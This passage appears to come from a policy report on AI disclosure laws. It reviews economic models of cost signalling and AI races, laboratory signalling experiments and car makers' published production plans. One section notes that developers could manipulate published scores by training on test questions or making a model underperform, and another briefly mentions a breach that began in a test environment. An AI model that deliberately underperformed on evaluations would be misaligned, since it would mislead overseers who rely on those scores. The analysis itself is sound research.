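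This result depends on the regulator being able to verify what the firm tells it. Otherwise, the firm would misreport whenever the truth led to stricter rules, though Antoniou and Tsakiris argue that fines would reduce this misreporting. The model also has no rival that could read the information, so it supports confidential reporting more than publication.

### Safety rules for AI developers that compete on quantity

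*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) contains the closest formal model for AI. In it, one company provides a language model to several firms that use it in their products and compete on quantity. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training before choosing how much to produce.

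In this model, accidents raise a firm's cost for every unit it sells. Safety training makes accidents rarer, which lowers that cost and lets the firm take business from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the training data halves the accident rate and product similarity is 0.5, the firms' target for safety data is about 15% above the profit-maximizing level for the industry with two firms and about 53% above it with five. The provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit its work brings the firms.

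Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces the provider's investment. A standard that firms already meet changes nothing, and a stricter one makes their products safer. Laufer and colleagues (2025), whose model has one provider and one firm, found that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the different result partly to modelling competition and bargaining directly.

Higher standards still reduce profits. If they are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents also increase investment and lower profits, while subsidies increase both but cost public money. The worked example leaves out these effects, since developer A stays in business whatever fee it has to pay.

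The main model can't show whether stricter safety rules offset a signalling loss. All its firms have the same costs and everyone knows them, so rivals would learn nothing new from a published figure. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of the US state laws. Its main measure of welfare doesn't count harm to consumers from accidents. No published model seems to combine AI safety rules, private costs and mandatory disclosure under quantity competition.

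In Tsoy's model, a firm that invests more in safety becomes a stronger competitor. If the model also included private costs, so that rivals could see a firm's safety results but not its costs, the firm might invest even more in safety to look efficient. This distortion could benefit the public, and a regulator that corrected it by reducing the investment could make the products more dangerous.

### What the regulator has to know

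The regulator has to know how rivals interpret the figures to set the right fee. If B ignored A's output, A would not overproduce, and a fee of 4 would make it produce two units too few at either cost. The average loss would be 4, the same amount the fee saves when B responds. A regulator that thinks there is a 50% chance that B responds should set a fee of only 2, which reduces the expected loss from 4 to 3.

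The regulator also has to know what kind of advantage a developer is trying to reveal. In the earlier example where A published its compute, a developer with cheap chips overproduced by four units, while one with efficient methods underproduced by three. If harm equals half the square of output, the best response is a fee of 4 per unit in the first case and a subsidy of about 3 per unit in the second. A regulator that confused the two would increase the loss.

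A fixed charge requires an even more precise estimate of costs. The charge of 60 works if A's low cost is 18. If that cost is 20, a low-cost A gains only about 50 by proving it to B instead of leaving B unsure. Both types may then produce just under 41 units to avoid the charge, so B learns nothing and the average loss is about 18, compared with about 8 without the charge.

More flexible rules can reduce how much the regulator has to know. *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025) proposes a "smart tax" whose rate depends on the industry's total emissions. Each firm knows something about its own costs and takes into account how its emissions affect the tax. The outcome is the one a planner would choose if it knew the average of the firms' private information. This is practical when there are only a few firms, as there are at the frontier of AI. However,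 the firms in Karp's model act only once, so they have no reason to try to influence what rivals or the regulator will believe later.

Karp also shows that the choice between a tax and a limit depends on whether costs and harm move together. If emissions are most harmful when firms most want to emit, a limit becomes more attractive. The same may be true of AI if the capabilities customers value most are also the most useful to criminals. A regulator would need evidence about misuse to know this, and compute figures wouldn't provide it.

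Confidential reports could give the regulator the cost information it lacks, but the regulator would find it hard to use them without revealing A's cost to B. If harm equals output squared, the ideal fee is 27⅓ for a low-cost A and 23⅓ for a high-cost A, so B could infer A's cost from its fee. A would then have no reason to overproduce and would choose the best output, but the regulator would have disclosed a trade secret it had promised to protect.

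If the regulator knows neither the costs nor how rivals will react, delaying publication would be safer than adjusting the safety rule. Delay loses the information effect of 8.5, but the regulator doesn't have to estimate anyone's costs.

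## Theory: published capabilities and safety in an AI race

Delaying publication stops a developer from signalling its costs, but it could do harm if developers are racing to build the most capable model. Evaluation results show rivals how far ahead a developer is and give clues about its costs. In a race model, most of the prize goes to the leader, a developer can move faster by cutting safety, and a disaster hurts every developer, including the one that causes it. In the cost-signalling example, by contrast, the developers share a market and third parties bear all the harm.

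### When cutting safety buys speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

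Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a speed of 0.6. The other team could match that speed by cutting its safety to 0.2, but it would have a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the other team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any safer, the other team would overtake it.

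The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster here is 60%, and it would approach 100% if the teams were almost level.

A team that knows only its own capability can't react to a close rival. With two teams, it sets its safety level at its capability divided by (1 + enmity), again capped at 1. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, they both choose the same safety level. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

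| Enmity | Highest possible capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

If developers already know their own capabilities, a disclosure law lets them see their rivals' too. This usually raises the risk in the table, but when enmity is 0.5 and the highest capability is 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42%.

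Publishing capabilities does the most harm, compared with each team knowing only its own, when capabilities vary widely. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, however strong they both are. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

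Armstrong and colleagues find that an AI race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. They thought AI researchers were close to that state in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A law that made developers run new tests could therefore increase the risk by showing them their own capabilities, even if the results stayed confidential. But developers already test their models for commercial reasons, so they might not learn much from the new tests.

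Having more teams also increases the risk when capabilities are public. With an enmity of 1 and a highest capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

### Far apart or close together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the fastest team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the slower of two states can still win. A "decisiveness" parameter, m, determines how much a lead in speed improves a state's chances. If two states are otherwise equal and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 95% when m is 30.

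Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one would gain little by taking risks, but those that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals have little to gain from cutting safety, so publication mainly helps by reassuring states that wrongly feared they were behind. When luck matters little, the danger from close rivals can outweigh the benefits of publication.

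In the paper's main example, enmity is 0.9 and the highest capability is 1.44. Publication reduces the risk if m is below about 6 and increases it above that. But the increase may be small. If the faster state is certain to win, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without publication.

Even in a race without luck, publication doesn't always increase the risk. Under the same formulas, if enmity is 0.5, it does so only when the highest capability is above about 1.7.

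Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of a close race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and was not hurrying its own satellite programme. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US gave the programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. The example shows that a public success can speed up a rival, but it is weaker evidence that the rival will cut safety.

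It is hard to say how decisive competition in AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each new AI model builds on earlier ones. But a developer with a slightly better model doesn't win every customer, and its rivals can catch up with their next release.

The paper also considers a race in which both states, including the loser, can cause a disaster, for example during their own tests. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both become less careful. AI developers that are behind also run risky tests, so a model that counts only the winner's safety probably understates the danger.

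### A minimum level of safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a minimum safety rule can reverse the effect of publishing capabilities. Suppose the law requires a safety level of at least 0.5, enmity is 1 and the highest capability is 2. If capabilities are public, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.7, because its rival couldn't catch up even at the legal minimum. Without the rule, the leader would choose only 0.2.

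| Rule | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 42% |
| Safety of at least 0.5 | 22% | 11% |

Publication now halves the risk instead of increasing it. A leader that can see its rival's capability knows how much of its lead it can give up for safety, so it doesn't have to go faster than necessary as a precaution. But the regulator has to be able to measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is much harder than comparing test scores.

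A stricter safety rule works less well if developers can meet it without slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. But the labs also raise their capabilities share from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customers, which cancels part of the benefit. The starting probability of 75% comes from a hypothetical scenario, so the change in risk is more informative than the absolute figures.

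Another approach is to make losing the race less bad for firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half its profits, and firms consider money going to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the pledge then affects safety as much as cutting enmity to 0.625 would. A leader that is 0.3 ahead would choose a safety of 0.48 instead of 0.3.

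Bova and colleagues find that the range of pledges firms would accept is often wider once capabilities are public. Publication could therefore make such an agreement easier to reach, but firms would still need to trust the winner to pay.

### Restraint that depends on watching a rival

Firms in the models so far choose their level of safety once. Real developers can speed up or slow down in response to one another, which makes early information more valuable.

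Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and institutions. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. If the more capable firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the threshold.

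To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that racing raises a firm's profit at a continuous rate of 60% a year, that its rival's racing lowers it at 50% a year, and that the firm discounts future profits at 15% a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is above it. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10% a year, compared with 5% if both pace.

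If the annual disaster rate is below 5%, the extra growth is worth the risk, so the firms race. If the rate is above 30%, a firm prefers to pace even if its rival races, because slowing down lowers its growth by only 30 percentage points. Between those rates, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm paces only because it expects its rival to pace as long as it does, and to race if it stops pacing.

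That threat works only if a firm soon notices when its rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and releasing it, when it becomes visible and starts to earn money. If the lag is a year, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. The rival then races too but never catches up. As long as there is no disaster, the first firm earns about 28% more than it would if the two were level.

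The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last, using the paper's formula and the same numbers.

| Annual disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 7% | 9 months |
| 10% | 22 months |
| 20% | 6 years |
| 30% or more | Any |

Delays matter most when the risk is barely high enough to justify restraint. At a rate of 7%, rivals have to see internal progress within nine months. Waiting a year to publish compute figures would weaken cost signalling and, because it exceeds that limit, could prevent developers from slowing down together.

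California's SB 53 does little to shorten this lag, because its risk summaries for internal models are confidential. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator, such as the independent organization METR, track their internal progress. Rivals would have to learn enough from the evaluator to know when to respond.

This version assumes that internal models pose no risk until they are released. That is too optimistic, because OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test environment. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret also takes on that risk sooner, which may make cheating less attractive.

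### How quickly firms notice that a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can stop developing but can't start again. The risk comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue.

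In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, firms compete on quantity, and research steadily lowers a firm's cost per unit. With one set of parameter values and perfect monitoring, the more advanced firm always stops after cutting its costs by 40% to 44%. The example has no cost signalling because everyone knows the costs.

If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops would fall behind for a long time before its rival noticed and stopped too. If they learn quickly enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, and the firms go only slightly past the limit under perfect monitoring.

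How quickly firms must learn that a rival has stopped racing also depends on how dangerous racing is. In another example, if one unit of time is a year, racing has a 63% chance of causing a disaster in the first year. Racing forever is then possible only if firms take more than 15 years, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped. With that much danger, even poor monitoring is enough to prevent endless racing between firms that trust each other to be rational.

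Faster monitoring can backfire when trust is low. Suppose, in the same example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average lag is more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still both stop at the start. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster, because each can keep racing while it waits for news that the other has stopped. If it is less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

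A law that cuts the lag from three years to one year could therefore do more harm than no law, while a cut to three months could help. This result depends on developers having very little trust in each other, which regulators have no obvious way to measure.

### Publishing discoveries instead of scores

Gan considers a much broader form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. A lab then can't get ahead of its rivals, because its discoveries help them too. Each lab also bears the full increase in risk from its research, since that research advances all of them. Labs therefore slow to the pace they would choose together.

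In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from a model that automates software engineering for AI to one that surpasses human experts in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that serves the labs' joint interests, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to about 6%.

This doesn't support publishing scores or compute totals, because a rival that learns a developer's score knows how far behind it is but can't use the score to catch up. Gan also notes that delays and private research would bring back some of the incentive to race, and that published discoveries would reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

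### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is usually dangerous because teams can use it only to decide how hard to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can also use it to make its own restraint depend on its rival's. A close race is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but two equally capable firms may be able to slow down together in Fudenberg and Koh's.

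The models also treat different facts as public. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both compare races in which firms know each other's capabilities with races in which they don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know where they started but see later changes only after a lag. An annual table of test scores might intensify competition between close rivals but still come too late to help them enforce restraint.

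In all these models, a disaster hurts the firm that causes it, so even a selfish firm has some reason to be careful. The developer in the cost-signalling example has no such reason, because all the harm falls on other people. The example better describes fraud or small cyberattacks, while the models better describe loss of control over AI, which would hurt the developer too. Monitoring won't lead developers to hold back a model that harms only other people, unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

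In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. They also note that AI labs were publishing capability results while still investing in safety, which fits poorly with Armstrong and colleagues' prediction. This is evidence against a race in which labs invest nothing in safety, but the labs might have invested more in safety if they had known less about each other.

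### When developers can manipulate the score

All these results assume that rivals accurately observe a developer's capabilities or its decision to stop. But a developer can inflate a published score by training on the test questions, or lower it by making the model underperform.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both teams would like the gap between them to look wider. Suppose again that their capabilities are 1 and 0.8 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader convinced its rival that the leader's capability was 1.2, the rival would take fewer risks, and the leader could win with a safety of almost 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the rival convinced the leader that the rival's capability was 0.6, the leader would take fewer risks, and the rival could overtake it with a safety of almost 0.6. Either lie, if believed, would lower the risk of disaster from 60% to about 40%.

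But rivals that understand these incentives won't assume the scores are accurate. If they can correct for the manipulation, as B does in the cost-signalling example, they learn the true capabilities and the results for public knowledge still hold. If they can't, each developer effectively knows only its own capability, and publication has little effect on the race.

Exaggeration can also provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US rapidly built up its arsenal. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

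Manipulation does more damage to agreements to slow down. A firm that secretly races has a reason to hold down its scores so that it looks slow. If it could do this indefinitely, the lag would never end, and in the example based on *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing would last only at disaster rates of 30% or more. A false announcement that a firm had stopped would also undermine the results in *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that news of a stop is always true.

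An audited compute figure is harder to keep artificially low than a test score, because a developer has to use chips to race. But publishing the figure promptly would also encourage developers to spend on compute as a signal to rivals. An outside evaluator could prevent some of this signalling by reviewing the compute records in confidence and telling rivals only whether each developer had kept to an agreed pace.

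## Laboratory markets: do people signal costs and read rivals' quantities?

The models so far assume that a developer will notice an incentive to look low-cost, and that rivals will interpret its published figures correctly. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying students to run imaginary firms. The experimenter sets each firm's costs and decides who sees what, so growing demand or cheaper chips can't explain a change in output, as they could in a real industry.

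### Learning to prove that costs are low

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, turned Roberts and Milgrom's limit-pricing model into a game between a monopolist and a rival. The monopolist's costs are high or low with equal probability, and only the monopolist knows which. The monopolist chooses an output from 1 to 7. The rival sees this output and decides whether to enter the market, which is profitable only if the monopolist's costs are high.

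Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, ran the game in 25 sessions of 12 to 16 students, usually with 36 games per session. The table shows the monopolist's payoffs for the most important outputs, in points worth a tenth of a cent each.

| Output | Low-cost, rival stays out | Low-cost, rival enters | High-cost, rival stays out | High-cost, rival enters |
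|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 568 | 276 | 444 | 168 |
| 4 | 628 | 352 | 408 | 132 |
| 5 | 610 | 334 | 182 | 56 |
| 6 | 592 | 316 | −38 | −188 |

If the rival ignored output, a low-cost monopolist would choose 4 and a high-cost one would choose 2. But a high-cost monopolist earns 408 instead of 168 if it copies the low-cost output of 4 and this keeps the rival out. A high-cost monopolist would never choose 6, because it would lose money even if the rival stayed out. An output of 6 therefore proves that costs are low, as the 45 units do in the worked example. Choosing 6 reduces a low-cost monopolist's payoff by only 36 points.

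A low-cost monopolist needs this proof only if a rival unsure of its costs would enter. In some sessions, the payoffs made entry the better choice for an unsure rival, and the intuitive criterion predicts that a low-cost monopolist produces 6 and a high-cost one produces 2. In other sessions, an unsure rival did better by staying out, so both types could settle on an output of 4.

The next table shows how often players chose a higher output than they would have if the rival ignored it. It covers the 12 sessions that used the payoffs above and instructions worded in terms of firms and industries.

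| Type of session and monopolist | Games 1–12 | Games 13–24 | Games 25–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure rival should enter, low-cost | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| Unsure rival should enter, high-cost | 40% | 51% | 53% |
| Unsure rival should stay out, low-cost | 12% | 18% | 19% |
| Unsure rival should stay out, high-cost | 47% | 52% | 60% |

In the first kind of session, low-cost players should always overproduce, but by the last 12 games they did so less than a third of the time. This lost them money, because raising output from 4 to 6 pays if it makes entry at least 13 percentage points less likely, and by then entry was on average more than 20 points less likely after 6 than after 4. At a 20-point difference, though, the move was worth only about 2 cents a game.

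Players learned with more practice. Cooper and Kagel report that in the 1997 experiment, students who returned for a second session overproduced in 85% of their low-cost turns by its last 12 games, and nearly all of them chose exactly 6. They had played about 60 games by then. A developer that published its figures every quarter would need 15 years to get as much practice, though its managers would presumably think harder about each decision than a student does.

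In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, monopolists at first ignored the rival. High-cost players then began to copy low-cost ones, and low-cost players moved to higher outputs only if the copying couldn't last. Copying is easier to discover than moving to a higher output, because high-cost players can see that rivals enter less often after the low-cost players' output of 4, while few players have tried 6.

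So until low-cost players learn to separate themselves, most of the overproduction may come from high-cost players. In the worked example, if half the high-cost developers copied the low-cost output of 41 and low-cost developers stayed at 41, the average loss would be 9 instead of the predicted 8, assuming harm equals half the square of output. B would also learn less about A's cost.

Rivals must also recognize the proof. In four sessions, Cooper and Kagel changed the high-cost payoffs for outputs of 6 and 7 from losses to small gains. A high-cost player could still earn at most 162 by choosing 6 and at least 168 by choosing 2, so the prediction did not change. But low-cost players now overproduced only 13% of the time in the last 12 games, and mostly chose 5.

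Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), in *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, also found that signalling develops faster when rivals can easily see which outputs a high-cost firm would never choose. This result is evidence against the intuitive criterion, which assumes rivals work this out however hard it is. An AI developer's rivals would find it very hard, because they don't have its payoff table and a high-cost developer with patient investors might be willing to lose money for years.

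The wording of the instructions made some difference too. In some sessions, Cooper and Kagel called the players "A" and "B" and didn't mention firms or costs. Only 45% of players in those sessions ever tried overproducing as a low-cost monopolist, compared with 61% in the sessions with business language. Managers know they are running a company, so the business sessions are probably the better guide to how they would behave.

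### When two firms share the secret

Signalling looks quite different when two firms share the same private information. In *Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab*, Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel (2009) ran 14 sessions, each with 12 students and 48 rounds. Each round, two established firms learned whether costs were high or low for the whole industry, and then each set a price. A third player saw both prices and decided whether to enter. Entry was profitable only if costs were low, so the established firms wanted to make costs look high.

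If everyone knew the costs, each established firm would charge 40 when costs were low and 60 when they were high. If costs are secret, several other outcomes are possible in theory, including one in which both firms charge 70 to prove that costs are high. To see whether secrecy distorted prices, Müller and colleagues told the entrant the true cost in only some sessions.

Whether entrants knew the cost made no significant difference to average prices, and most players chose 40 or 60. Entrants also inferred the cost well from prices. In the second half of the sessions where staying out paid least, entrants who didn't know the cost entered 91% of the time when it was low and 7% when it was high, compared with 94% and 0% for entrants who knew it.

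One firm can't easily mislead the entrant here, because the other firm's price reveals the truth. Both firms would have to mislead the entrant together, which was hard to arrange because the experimenters changed the groups every round. One student complained afterwards of trying a high price to confuse the entrant and getting no cooperation from the other firm.

Some did try it more often when the entrant earned more by staying out. In that setting, two established firms with low costs charged 50 each, or 50 and 60, in about 30% of cases. Entrants who didn't know the cost missed more good opportunities. They entered 68% of the time when it was low, compared with 84% for those who knew.

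AI developers share some costs, such as the market price of chips, and a newcomer that saw each developer's figures could compare them. Müller and colleagues cite a model by Joseph Harrington in which the newcomer sees only the market price, which reflects the firms' combined output. In that model, the firms do distort their output. Publishing only an industry total might therefore hide each developer's own costs but make it easier for developers as a group to mislead newcomers about the costs they share. The experiment doesn't show how a developer would behave if only it knew its costs, and the players chose prices, not quantities.

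### Copying the most profitable rival

Published figures can change output even when no firm has private information about its costs. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, had 96 students play in groups of four for 40 rounds. All firms had the same costs, which every player knew. Half the groups chose quantities. After each round, some of these groups saw only the average quantity of the other three firms, while the rest also saw each rival's quantity and profit.

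| Average over the last 20 rounds | Quantity per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Players saw only the average | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| Players also saw each rival's quantity and profit | 83.4 | 52.2 |
| *Cournot prediction* | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| *Prediction if players copy the most profitable firm* | 89.4 | 31.8 |
| *Prediction if firms collude* | 49.7 | 151.0 |

The extra information lowered the price by nearly a third. Even the least productive group that saw individual figures produced more than the most productive group that didn't. The gap was wider in the last five rounds, at 86.1 units against 74.2.

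Huck and colleagues explain this by imitation. The next table uses the experiment's price formula to show what happens when all four firms produce the Cournot quantity of 74.5 and then one of them changes its output.

| One firm's new output | That firm's profit | Each rival's profit | Each firm's profit if all four copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.5 (no change) | 5,550 | 5,550 | 5,550 |
| 80 | 5,520 | 5,277 | 4,640 |
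| 60 | 5,340 | 6,270 | 7,080 |

The firm that produces 80 earns less than it did before but more than its rivals, so it looks like the one to copy. Once all the firms copy it, they earn much less. A firm that cares more about beating its rivals than about its own profit would raise output for the same reason, and some AI developers may be firms of this kind.

A player who asks what would happen if everyone did the same would copy the firm that produces 60, even though it earns the least. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, tested both habits in three-firm markets. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive outcome, following the "exemplary" firm leads to collusion, and forming beliefs about rivals and acting on those beliefs leads to the Cournot quantity. Offerman and colleagues gave players three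 kinds of information, each meant to encourage one of these habits, and the results largely matched the predictions.

The effect of a disclosure law therefore depends partly on whether it requires developers to publish profits as well as quantities. Compute figures alone wouldn't show developers which of them was the most profitable, so they couldn't copy that developer. They could still see who was limiting their compute and decide to do the same. These effects were weaker in Huck and colleagues' groups that chose prices instead of quantities. Seeing individual figures lowered the average price in those groups from 45.2 to 41.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

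Imitation may also wear off. According to Sokol's post *From Imitation to Collusion*, Daniel Friedman and three colleagues showed players every firm's quantity and profit but didn't explain how the market worked. With two or three firms, the price fell almost to cost within 50 rounds. But the game ran for 1,200 rounds, and players eventually stopped copying the most profitable firm and began to match each other's quantities, which moved output towards the collusive level. A 40-round experiment would have ended before this change. Huck and colleagues' results therefore don't establish that publishing individual figures keeps prices low for good, at least where there are only two or three firms.

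### Choosing what to disclose

In all the experiments above, the researcher decided what rivals would see. In *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998), a player acting as a manager instead chose whether to disclose private information about costs to a competitor, which then chose how much to produce.

When the information was about industry-wide costs, managers disclosed bad news and withheld good news, and the competitor adjusted its output. Theory predicts this, since a competitor that learns its own costs will be high has a reason to produce less. An AI developer that expected a chip shortage would similarly gain by warning everyone.

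The results for a firm's own costs fit the signalling argument less well. A low-cost manager should want to disclose and a high-cost one should not, but managers' choices didn't depend on whether the news was good or bad. The competitor's output also didn't depend on whether the manager had disclosed. The competitor may have been right to ignore silence, because it learns nothing from silence if managers disclose good and bad news equally often.

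In the earlier example of redaction, B took a blacked-out page as a sign of high costs. These managers and competitors didn't behave that way, so a right to redact might protect a high-cost developer better than the theory suggests. One experiment is limited evidence, but it is the only one here that gives firms the choice the US state laws give AI developers.

### From students to AI companies

No published experiment seems to add a regulator, or harm to third parties, to a cost-signalling game, so nobody appears to have tested, even with students, whether a stricter safety rule can offset the distortion. A fairly cheap test would be to charge monopolists in Cooper, Garvin and Kagel's game a fixed amount for choosing an output of 4 or more, and see whether low-cost players stopped overproducing once paying the charge was enough to prove that their costs were low.

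Companies might signal more or less than students do. Cooper and Kagel's players earned $17.50 on average for nearly two hours, and a company with billions at stake could hire people to work out in a week what took the students 60 games. But the students had printed tables of everyone's payoffs and the exact odds that a monopolist's costs were high, and AI developers have neither. The students also signalled much less when the proof was only slightly harder to spot.

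The experiments give good reason to think that people can learn to signal their costs, and that they react to what they see rivals do. We can't tell from them how much a few large AI developers would overproduce. The low-cost monopolists moved from 4 to 6 because, in Cooper, Garvin and Kagel's payoff table, 6 was the least expensive way to prove their costs were low. They would have chosen a different number under a different table.

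## Disclosure rules in other industries

Companies outside AI have published production plans, emissions, chemical recipes and test results for decades, some by law and some by choice. Economists have used these records to study how competitors react when a firm's figures become public. No study covered here tests the whole cost-signalling argument, but several test one step of it. Others find that rivals use published information to copy a method or to keep prices high.

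### Car makers that announced their plans

From 1965 to 1995, American car makers told a trade journal, *Ward's Automotive Reports*, how many cars they planned to build. No law required this. The journal published the plans up to six months ahead and updated them about once a month. It printed every company's figures in the same issue, so each company saw its rivals' plans only after giving its own. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared nearly 7,000 of these plans with what General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and the much smaller American Motors did next.

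In theory, when a company announces a large production plan, its rivals should cut output if they take the plan as a sign of low costs and raise output if they take it as a sign of strong demand. Suppose Ford announces plans to build 1,000 more cars than GM expected. In a simple two-firm quantity model with identical products, GM should build 500 fewer if Ford's costs have fallen, and 1,000 more if demand has risen.

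When Ford's first announced production plan for a month was 1,000 cars higher, GM's next plan rose by 196. An extra 1,000 cars in GM's plan for the month ahead also led Ford to build 86 more, and an extra 1,000 in Ford's led Chrysler to build 211 more. GM and Chrysler didn't react to each other's plans, perhaps because their cars competed less directly.

GM's increase of 196 lies between the model's two predictions, so GM may have inferred something about Ford's costs as well as about demand, but the information about demand mattered more. Exaggerated plans would have led rivals to build more cars, so a car maker had little reason to exaggerate.

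Doyle and Snyder also examined labour strikes, which in effect raise one company's costs sharply for a while. When strikes reduced Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more than it had first planned. This supports the cost-signalling argument's assumption that firms produce more when they know a rival's costs are high. But everyone can see a strike, so GM didn't have to infer Ford's costs from a published quantity.

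The study's main weakness is that the journal published plans throughout the 30 years, so there is no period without publication for comparison. The companies may also have been reacting to the same economic news at different speeds. Doyle and Snyder doubt this because GM and Ford each responded to the other's earlier plans, as did Ford and Chrysler, whereas a difference in speed would make only the slower company appear to follow the faster one.

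### Why the plans were too high

Even though exaggeration seemed pointless, actual output fell short of the plans by an average of 5.8%. Some of the shortfall was bad luck, because strikes, bad weather and shortages of parts can easily cut a month's output but rarely increase it.

*Production Targets* (Caruana and Einav, 2006) used the same data and found a pattern that bad luck doesn't easily explain. On average, the three largest companies' targets started about 5% above eventual output, rose to about 10% above it two or three months before production, and then fell back.

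They attribute this to the expense of changing a plan once a company has hired workers and ordered parts. A high target therefore partly commits the company to high output, which gives its rivals a reason to produce less. Each company raises its target to avoid falling behind, then cuts it as the production date approaches because its rival's target is high too.

In Caruana and Einav's main numerical example, this contest makes each of two firms produce about 11% more than it would if both chose their output only once. Profits fall by about 17% and the price by about a fifth. Buyers benefit, as they do from overproduction in the cost-signalling example.

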